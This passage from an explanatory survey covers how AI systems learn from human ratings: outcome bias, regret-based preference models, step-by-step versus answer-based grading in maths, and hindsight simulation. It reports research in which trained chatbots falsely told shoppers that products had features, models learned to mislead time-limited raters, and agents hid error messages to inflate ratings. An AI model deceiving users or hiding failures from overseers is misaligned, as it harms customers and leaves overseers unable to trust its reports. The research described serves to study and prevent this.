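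Estimated scores can all be too high or too low by the same amount, and this error is hard to avoid. When the segments are equally long, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change how well the scores fit the comparisons, so the best actions may come out at +0.5 or −0.5 instead of zero. If a database agent gets +0.5 for every sensible step, it can raise its total without limit by running the same test again and again, much as the virtual dogs collected praise by walking in loops. If every score is half a point too low, even a sensible step lowers the agent's total, so it will skip any check whose omission is penalised by less than half a point.

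Knox and colleagues tested this in simulated grids by studying loops, routes that return to their starting point. If the scores along the best loop add up to a positive total, the agent will keep going round and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when continuing would be better. The researchers compared agents that added up the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the total for the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

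A partial remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for each of the extra steps. This gives the scores a fixed point. In the simulations it moved the best action's score closer to zero, but not all the way, and Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards finishing or not finishing often remains.

Another solution is to skip the reward model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) starts from the regret formula and replaces each action's advantage with the logarithm of the probability the policy gives that action. The developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the rejected one. The policy has no loops to exploit because no reward is added up. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method.

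Neither method can correct for a rater who judged the result. If an owner prefers the lucky careless job, contrastive preference learning makes skipping the backup more likely, because the preference counts as evidence that skipping was the better choice. Fitting the regret formula to the 90 per cent preference for the risky option gives that option an advantage of 2.2 points over the safe one. A developer who uses the regret formula therefore has to make sure that raters judge decisions.

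### Why single replies hide the difference

Chat training usually avoids these problems because the segments are short. The rater compares two replies to the same message. Each reply counts as one action because, although the model writes it piece by piece, nobody responds between the pieces. With only one action, the developer has no scores to add up, and according to the 2023 paper, would run the same code whether the reply's score was a reward or an advantage. A constant error also makes no difference, because it affects both replies equally and the model can't raise its score by adding steps.

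The two interpretations still differ in what they imply about the rest of the conversation. Developers have typically trained on each reply without considering later messages. If the score is a reward, this is hard to justify, because a good question may only prove useful two messages later. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's expected effect on later messages, so ignoring them does no harm. Knox and colleagues think the advantage interpretation better explains how systems such as ChatGPT learned from preferences.

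Chat raters are also less likely to be influenced by luck, because they usually don't find out what happened to the person who followed the reply's advice. Someone rating an agent's log, however, often sees the test pass or the table break.

Long agent tasks also differ in how many steps they take, and their consequences may come after the log ends. Partial return, regret and the change in expected return can then rank the same two logs differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of formula to matter most for language models trained on longer tasks, but their experiments used only grids.

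Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested how well models judge longer tasks. They built 1,171 pairs of agent logs. In each pair, both agents had the same request and tools, but one had worked better. Three language models scored the logs using detailed rules that covered, for example, whether an agent understood an error before trying again. Two people who independently chose the better log in a sample of 291 pairs agreed well with each other.

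The best of the reward models and general-purpose models tested picked the right log 69.96 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell sharply on the longest logs, above about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and several judges did worse than chance. The judges included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have overtaken, so these figures may understate current judges' accuracy.

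When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. They also gave credit for unnecessary tool calls and for retrying a failed call without changing anything. In each case they rewarded visible activity or success in the log, even though the decision behind it was poor. That resembles judging by partial return, although Wang and colleagues didn't fit any of the formulas to the judges' choices. They also didn't vary luck while keeping the agent's decisions the same, which would be needed to tell whether a judge of agent logs goes by regret or by the change in expected return.

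## How the result gets into step-by-step grading

The result can still affect the grades when each step of a job is graded separately, even though this seems like a way to keep luck out of training. Developers have tried step-by-step grading mostly in mathematics, where a person can check each line of a solution, and even there human labellers often know the right answer while they grade. Automatic labels depend on whether later attempts reach that answer, and a process reward model can end up scoring little except the last line.

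### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They trained one model to imitate written solutions line by line. They trained a second on its own attempts, starting from five worked examples and keeping only the attempts that ended in the right answer. Each model answered the test problems by majority vote over 96 attempts. The two gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3 and 23.5 per cent). When the answer was right, raters found a reasoning mistake in 11.4 per cent of the first model's solutions and 19.8 per cent of the second's.

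Those last two figures are rough. Counting only the solutions that both raters faulted gives 4.8 and 7.9 per cent, and counting those that either rater faulted gives 18.0 and 31.7 per cent. But some of the mistakes were clear. One solution worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right total for two days.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from a set called MATH, and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used the labels to train a process reward model, then tested it by having it pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked one with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers did. On 234 questions from recent science and maths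 exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9 per cent and the final-answer model 63.8 per cent.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels did best, followed by those trained on a single label per solution that counted it as correct only if every step was sound. Models trained on labels that checked only the final answer did worst. This suggests that answer-checking does worse partly because it counts faulty solutions with right answers as correct. However, all these tests counted a reward model's pick as a success if its final answer was right, so they don't directly measure how well the model recognises sound reasoning.

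### What the labellers saw

A labeller who knows the right answer can tell whether a solution failed, and so whether there is a mistake to look for. Labellers varied in how much they knew. The table includes a later study, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which people with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first faulty step in each of 3,400 solutions.

| Study | What labellers saw besides the solution | Which solutions they graded |
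|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues (training labels) | A full reference solution | Solutions to problems the model usually got wrong |
| Lightman and colleagues | The right final answer | About 86% ended wrongly |
| Zheng and colleagues | A reference solution and the right answer | Half had the right answer |

Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the reference answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions so that labellers wouldn't favour one route. Zheng and colleagues supplied both answers and solutions because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated over a step when they weren't sure of the right approach. These are good reasons, and in maths the reference probably makes the labels more accurate. None of the three studies compared labels made with and without the answer, so the size of any bias is unknown.

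How often raters agreed hints that a solution's final answer may affect how they grade its steps. Uesato and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the training problems, which the model usually got wrong, kappa for locating the first mistake was 0.915. On solutions with right answers, kappa for deciding whether the reasoning contained any mistake was 0.34. Uesato and colleagues think mistakes are subtler when the answer is right. A wrong answer may also have pushed raters towards the same verdict, as a permanent injury seems to have done for the anaesthesiologists. Because the two tasks were different, the figures can't show which explanation is right.

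Results also affected which solutions people graded. Lightman and colleagues chose wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because each one was sure to contain a mistake the model had missed. This made the labels more useful for their cost, but it also meant the dataset contained few solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

Even the instructions Lightman and colleagues gave raters required them to look ahead a little, because a positive step had to be correct and also make progress towards the solution. A correct step that made no progress was neutral. This distinction hardly affected the score, which fell only from 78.2 to 77.4 per cent when they counted neutral steps as bad instead of good.

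### How often a right answer hides a faulty step

Zheng and colleagues also counted how many solutions with right answers contained a faulty step:

| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | Competition | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

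A developer who rewarded these Omni-MATH solutions for their answers would have rewarded faulty reasoning about half the time, though labellers counted a step as faulty for a missing condition or justification as well as for a false statement.

The solutions came from twelve open models of 2024 or earlier, and models have become far better at mathematics since then, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The rise with difficulty may have persisted, because it appeared in all the models tested. Zheng and colleagues also threw out about 30 per cent of solutions because the labellers couldn't agree, and under 1 per cent because the answer was wrong but the labellers had found no mistake. Throwing out this second group is reasonable in maths, where a wrong answer proves that something went wrong earlier, but the same rule would be bad for the database jobs, where the careful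 assistant lost orders without making any mistake.

### Labels from repeated attempts

Because human step labels are expensive, many developers instead generate continuations from each step, called rollouts, and score the step by the share that reach the known answer.

Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and customers return 15 pens. A model writes "12 × 8 = 86" when the product is 96. It then finishes the problem from that line eight times. In six continuations it corrects the multiplication and reaches the right answer, 81. In the other two it carries on with 86 and gets 71. The false line therefore gets a score of 0.75. If the developer uses yes-or-no labels and counts a step as correct when any continuation succeeds, this line is labelled correct.

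The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a sound first step may score zero because the model can't do the rest. If each continuation from that step had a one in ten chance of succeeding, all eight would fail 43 per cent of the time (0.9^8), and the developer would label the sound step as wrong. If the model repaired a false step one time in ten, the developer would label that step correct 57 per cent of the time. Both steps get the same mix of labels because the method measures only how likely the model is to reach the answer.

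In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained process reward models on several kinds of step label and gave them two tests. In the first, the model had to find the first faulty step in ProcessBench solutions. The score, F1, is high only if the model both locates mistakes in flawed solutions and passes sound ones. In the second, the model had to pick one of eight solutions, and the score was how often its pick had the right answer.

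| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Picking a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, published dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, new dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels worked best for finding mistakes, even though they were the smallest dataset. The larger rollout dataset was slightly better for picking right answers. A majority vote among the eight solutions beat all four models at that task, with 66.2 per cent. A developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen the rollout labels.

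The model trained on the new rollout data also wrongly reported a mistake in 59 per cent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 13 per cent for the model trained on human labels. This would be expected if sound steps on hard problems had often been labelled as wrong. A stricter cut-off, requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed, made the results worse. It would catch more of the false steps that a model can repair, but it would also reject more sound steps on problems the model usually fails.

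Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining rollouts with a language-model judge, keeping a solution only when both put the first mistake at the same step. This left about 40 per cent of the data, and a model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their two final models, trained on a larger set filtered this way, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

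### When a step grader judges the answer

Developers normally combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution by multiplying them or taking the lowest, so the lowest step score strongly influences which solution wins. Zhang and colleagues found that in four published process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. If its position were random, a seven-step solution would have its lowest score there about 14 per cent of the time. Real mistakes mostly come earlier, and in ProcessBench many are in the first few steps.

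Zhang and colleagues think this happened because developers chose and tuned their models by how often the models picked right answers. A process reward model that marks down faulty reasoning behind a right answer gains nothing on that test, and it may lose if it picks a solution with a wrong answer instead. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't train the same model with and without such tuning. The labels could also be responsible. At least one of the four models learned from rollouts, and a rollout label at the last step records only whether the answer is right, because there is nothing left to continue.

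The clearest evidence of a problem comes from the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers and faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of a base model on published rollout labels, which score steps from results, and another on human labels. Averaged over the four problem sets, the rollout version located the mistake in 3.8 per cent of these solutions and the human-label version in 38.2 per cent. The larger of their own final models located it in 58.1 per cent.

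### Whether results could be enough in principle

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie, proves that a learner can recover useful step rewards from total scores alone, which suggests that step labels aren't needed in theory. For example, if database jobs with only a backup earn 3 points and jobs with a backup and a test earn 5, the test must be worth 2. With enough varied jobs, a developer can choose step rewards whose sums fit the totals, then train on those.

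The paper bounds how far the estimated value of a policy can be from its true value. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored runs and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures coverage, and it is large if the policy often takes actions that are rare in the data. To keep the same guarantee when jobs become twice as long, a developer needs eight times as many runs. That is expensive, but it grows much more slowly than earlier analyses suggested, in which the cost could rise exponentially with the number of steps.

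The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards, but a maths answer check doesn't add up the validity of the steps. The false line about pens loses no marks if a later line repairs it, so even unlimited data of this kind may not show that the line was false. A developer could instead define the true reward as one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. The theorem would then apply, but the learner would learn what leads to right answers, which is different from sound reasoning.

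The same paper proves a second result that is relevant to rollout labels. A step's success rate can be a misleading reward, but its advantage, the change it makes to the expected result, is a safe one. In the pen problem, suppose every attempt succeeded before the false line and three-quarters succeed after it. The false line's success rate is 0.75, far higher than the 0.10 of a sound step on a hard problem. But its advantage is −0.25, while the sound step's is zero if the chance of success was already 0.10. The advantage therefore corrects for the difficulty of the problem, but it can't detect a mistake that the model always repairs, because that doesn't change the chance of success.

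### Step judgments learned from answers alone

Training a model on answers sometimes also teaches it to check steps. Uesato and colleagues noticed this in 2022 with a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but the answer labels it had learned from only 77 per cent. They suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. Training a policy on this reward model's scores, instead of directly on right answers, cut the share of right-answer solutions with reasoning mistakes from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They warned that the effect might be specific to maths.

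*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a deliberate method, called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels every step and predicts whether the solution is correct overall. It earns a reward only if that last prediction is right. Since checking the steps helps with the prediction, training also tends to strengthen the checking. The researchers compared several methods on the same base model, a small version of Qwen3:

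| Method | Labels used | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 63.8 |
| ImplicitPRM, 197,000 solutions | Results | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV, 197,000 solutions | Results | 45.3 |
| SCAN | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| TIPS, 3,200 solutions | Results | 77.7 |

TIPS raised the score from 60.3 to 85.2 on a version of the base model designed to reason at length. That beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which scored about 79 without special training, though OpenAI's older o1-mini reached 87.9. The written reasoning seems to be essential, since training improved the model's F1 by 0.7 points when it output only labels, compared with 13.9 when it also wrote out its reasoning.

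These strong scores weaken the claim that good step judgments require step labels. They don't show that learning from results works better than learning from human labels, because no model in the matched comparison learned from human labels, and PRM800K's 56.5 came from an older base model. F1 also groups different kinds of flawed solution together. Only 23 per cent of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench have right answers, so a model can score well while missing many of the errors in those solutions.

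Other work from 2026 is less favourable to training on results alone. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, trained a model to predict the final result from a solution's steps, then gave each step credit for how much it moved the prediction. Their step grader scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. The score may be low partly because the method measures more than whether a step is correct, so a true but unnecessary line should earn almost no credit. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step annotations remained particularly important for locating mistakes, and that a model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. These annotations don't have to come from humans, since the best model in its comparison was one of Zhang and colleagues', whose step labels came from rollouts and a language-model judge.

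TIPS can also go wrong. With one weaker base model, predictions of the result kept improving, but the step judgments improved at first and then got worse. The researchers think the model found a shortcut for spotting wrong solutions without properly locating the mistake. A developer who tracked only its predictions of the result would have missed the decline.

The gains were smaller outside maths. On AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first bad step in an agent's log, TIPS raised three base models' average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 points, but none reached 50 per cent. The researchers point out that an agent often fails because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, even though no single step in the log is clearly invalid.

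Their theory says when the method should stop working. It gives a minimum for how much the model's written thoughts must reveal about which steps are sound:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the result − uncertainty left by wrong predictions − uncertainty about the result once the soundness of each step is known

Suppose that before thinking, the model has no idea whether a solution is correct, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its final predictions are wrong 10 per cent of the time, that subtracts 0.47 bits. In maths, knowing which steps are sound nearly settles the result, so the last term is close to zero and the thoughts must contain at least roughly 0.53 bits of information about the steps. Now suppose luck reverses the result of one job in five, whatever the quality of the work. Even a perfect judge of the steps would then mispredict 20 per cent of results, so each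 of the last two terms would be at least 0.72 bits. The minimum falls below zero, so the theory no longer guarantees that the model learns anything about the steps, though it still might.

### Training on step scores or on answers

The studies so far are mostly about the grader. Whether a policy should train on step scores or on final answers is a separate question, and recent experiments on it have had mixed results.

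In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. It got 63.7 per cent of test problems right when rewarded for its steps, and 53.8 per cent when rewarded for its answers. But on a sample of 45 problems, its reasoning was valid in 22 per cent of solutions after training on steps alone and 40 per cent after training on answers alone. These results don't support the claim in the abstract that step rewards also lead to more valid reasoning. A mixture of nine parts steps to one part answers did best, with valid reasoning in 60 per cent of solutions.

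The reward may explain this. A step earned credit if its calculation matched one in the reference solution. The model could therefore gain by producing matching calculations without connecting them sensibly, and could lose credit for taking a sound alternative route. The model trained on steps alone wrote long, sometimes repetitive solutions. Because this method rewards resemblance to a known path to the answer, calling it process supervision hides how much it depends on the reference.

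In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that training a policy directly on a process reward model's scores raised the scores while the share of right answers stayed flat. To fix this, they train on the answer check whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. They use step scores only when every attempt fails, because the answer check then can't distinguish between the attempts. Before training, the smaller of their two models failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of MATH problems.

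Agrawal and colleagues also distrust step scores because the scores match the answer check less well on harder problems, where many solutions with right answers get low scores. But on the hardest set in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. Some of the process reward model's low scores may therefore be correct, but a developer who treats the answer check as the truth will count them all as errors.

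In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that training on results favours shortcuts that predict the reward as well as real reasoning does, and that step checks can rule these shortcuts out. Their proof assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than real reasoning and can't produce steps that pass the checks. The second assumption is doubtful for graders that miss most of the faulty steps behind right answers.

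For maths, results alone can now train a good step grader if the model reasons in writing and starts out reasonably capable. Simple rollout labels seem weaker. How much step rewards help the policy depends heavily on what they measure.

### Why maths is a special case

Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome supervision to agree more closely in maths than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

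Maths also lacks the uncertainty that makes decisions hard to grade. The line "12 × 8 = 86" is false whether or not a later line corrects it, but skipping a backup and test is a mistake only if the change is likely enough to do damage. In the database example it was a mistake, because one untested change in 20 wrecked the table. If only one in 1,000 did, skipping the two hours of precautions would lead to an average of 0.4 hours of rebuilding, so it would be the better choice. The step would look the same in the log either way, and a labeller couldn't learn from a reference solution which odds applied.

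Luck plays no part in the right answer to a maths problem, so a labeller who is shown that answer knows that any solution that misses it contains a mistake. But if a labeller learns that the disk failed, hindsight bias may lead them to fault a step that was sound at the time.

However, rollouts are easier to justify for decisions than for maths. How well a choice tends to turn out is a large part of what makes a decision good, while it has no bearing on whether a line of algebra is valid. A developer could record the hours lost in each continuation, instead of just success or failure, and compare the averages with and without the backup and test.

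All continuations from a saved point start from the same facts, including those the assistant couldn't see. If the change contains a hidden fault, every continuation that runs it untested will wreck the table. If the change is sound, none will. Skipping the test therefore scores 0 or 1, even though its chance of success, given what the assistant could see, was 0.95. Running more continuations won't fix this. The developer would need to run many different changes that would have looked the same to the assistant, with faulty and sound ones in their real proportions.

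## What goes wrong when raters judge before the result is known

Luck can't sway raters who don't yet know how a job turned out. A developer could therefore ask the shop's owner to rate the database job at noon, before the disk fails. But at noon the owner has to predict whether the work will hold up, and most of what the owner knows about it comes from the assistant. An assistant that learns to make the owner optimistic will get better ratings without doing better work.

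### A chatbot that knows more than the customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a chatbot that advises customers of an online shop. The customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and wants the cheapest that meets one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, with some entries marked as not specified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot about them.

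Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop whose service it rated more satisfying. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons.

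When the customer rated the service right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but lowered true utility. In one case, two televisions had 8K resolution, and the cheapest television, at $1,010, had no resolution listed. The trained chatbot told the customer that the cheapest had 8K, and the customer bought it. An honest answer would have disappointed the customer before the rating, whereas the false one delayed the disappointment until after delivery.

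A follow-up by the same team, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often the chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. They ran 1,200 conversations for each of three versions of the chatbot's table:

| What the chatbot's table listed | Claimed the feature before training (%) | Claimed it after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
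| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Before training, about 73 per cent of the chatbot's claims that the feature was present matched the table (87.5 out of 120.2). Afterwards only 39 per cent did, barely more than the 33 per cent a customer would get by assuming that every product had the feature.

Liang and colleagues estimated the chatbot's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that training had weakened the link between those beliefs and its claims, so the problem wasn't simply that the chatbot had become confused. Training also produced more statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who checked each sentence for truth could miss such statements, and they did more harm to customers' choices after training than before.

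### Showing the consequences before the rating

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the chatbot advises the simulated customer, who decides what to buy. A language model (the "world model") then predicts what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The customer sees this prediction before choosing between the two shops, and training proceeds as usual.

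These results are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot on a reward model's scores, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
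| DPO | After simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Those customers would have been better off buying nothing, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight raised true utility to 0.18, still far below the maximum of 1. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

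They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, with half using each version. Each participant had a requirement for the product, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
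|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings also did not correlate significantly with true utility.

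Outcome bias may have lowered some of the second ratings. The gap in true utility is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the service. The test still somewhat favours hindsight, because raters learned from the simulated consequences whether the product met the requirement, and meeting it is the largest part of the true utility score. Participants spent no money of their own, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance.

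Both versions of Llama-3-8B were trained further on shopping conversations alone, but training on immediate ratings also hurt performance outside shopping. On HaluEval, which tests how well models recognise made-up answers, it cut accuracy at question answering from 57 to 50 per cent, while the hindsight version scored 58.

### What the simulation assumes

Liang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two estimates of the customer's expected utility. The foresight value is based on what the customer believes after the conversation, and the hindsight value is based on the world model's information. Suppose buying the cheapest television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. It doesn't, but the chatbot has convinced the customer that there is a 95 per cent chance it does. The foresight value of buying it is then 0.9 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1), and the hindsight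 value is −1 if the world model has the right facts. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by sounding more certain, but this can't raise the hindsight value if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's information.

They also prove that feedback improves as the rater sees further ahead. Suppose the rater sees N steps of consequences and chooses by the logistic formula, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The difference in scores that drives the rater's choice is then within this distance of the difference the rater would use after seeing everything:

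γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the possible error is 3.1 points after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. An error of 3.1 points is enough to reverse most choices, so a short look ahead may guarantee very little when consequences are slow to appear.

The theorem assumes the rater sees what actually happens next. It doesn't cover the simulator's mistakes and, like the partial return formula, it doesn't remove the effect of luck.

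Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is still safe from manipulation, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. When they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12. But a chatbot could exploit a fixed error without manipulating anyone. For example, if the simulator always predicted that cheap laptops would last ten years, training would favour recommending them.

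Shopping is also easy to simulate, because whether a television has 8K is a fact about the product. Predicting whether a database change will cause trouble in six months is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

The method also relied on a model in place of human raters. To test this substitute, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority every time about which shop was better, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and the model may not share people's outcome bias.

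Hindsight can also miss a problem that the result doesn't reveal. In one test case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied to learn that the racks were adjustable, since that didn't reveal the cheaper option. The purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues warn that this kind of training may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

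### Readers with three minutes

An earlier experiment suggested that training could make models better at misleading people even on questions with a definite answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked 35 people to judge answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned more money. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted as correct:

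| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, reward model fitted to general chat preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models barely improved at the tasks. On the reading questions, they learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Models trained on whether their output was actually correct misled people far less often.

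Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found problems the original paper had not mentioned. The reward models for the reading task never saw the text, so they couldn't tell which answers were right. The model in training saw only a short piece of the text, and for about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions this wasn't enough to work out the answer. Under those conditions, the model could improve its score only by sounding more persuasive.

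Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the chat-preference reward model. They used a newer model, had it reason in writing, and showed the whole text to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original had shown no improvement. When they cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

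In a statement included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team responded that cutting long inputs is common, and that real raters with little time can't check a long text either. The second point is reasonable, but a rater with three minutes can still look something up, while the input to these reward models left out the text needed to check an answer. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence of what can happen when the training signal has no access to the facts. That lack of access is also why false claims were rewarded in the shopping experiments.

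### Raters who see only part of the work

The shopping customers couldn't see the product table. Someone rating an AI agent's finished work may have a similar problem, because much of that work happens out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what a model learns from such ratings. Their rater sees a log, estimates what probably happened, and judges the job by the average reward implied by that estimate. Ordinary RLHF treats this judgment as if the rater had seen everything.

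Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. The following example keeps their structure but uses made-up numbers. An owner asks an assistant to install a reporting tool, and the installation works half the time. A working tool is worth 6 points, and not trying is worth 0. A failure with visible errors is worth −4, and one with hidden errors is worth −5 because the fault is harder to find.

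If the installation works, the log records that. If it fails and the assistant hides the errors, the log is blank, as it would be if the assistant had never tried. The owner thinks a blank log has a 20 per cent chance of meaning a hidden failure, so the owner values a blank log at −1 point (0.2 × −5).

| What the assistant does | True average | Average as it looks to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
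| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Training on the owner's ratings therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them stops improving its ratings only if the owner thinks that at least 80 per cent of blank logs conceal a failure. An owner that suspicious would also rate an assistant at least four points too low when it had sensibly chosen not to use the tool.

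Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a model makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and gets a better rating as a result. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the model does worse work to stop the rater from underestimating it.

As an example of overjustification, suppose another tool is worth 6 points and leaves the log blank when it installs correctly. The assistant can produce a detailed log instead, but reading it takes time the owner values at 2 points. If the owner thinks a blank log has a 50 per cent chance of meaning success, a quiet installation seems worth 3 points and a detailed one 4, so the assistant learns to write long logs. If the owner trusts blank logs more, the quiet installation looks better, but so does doing nothing, because that also leaves the log blank.

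Suppose each course of events always produces the same log. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to the rater. They also show that a model can learn to hide bad luck, and to reveal good luck even when doing so makes its actual performance worse. The helpers in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game did much the same when they chose which rolls to show.

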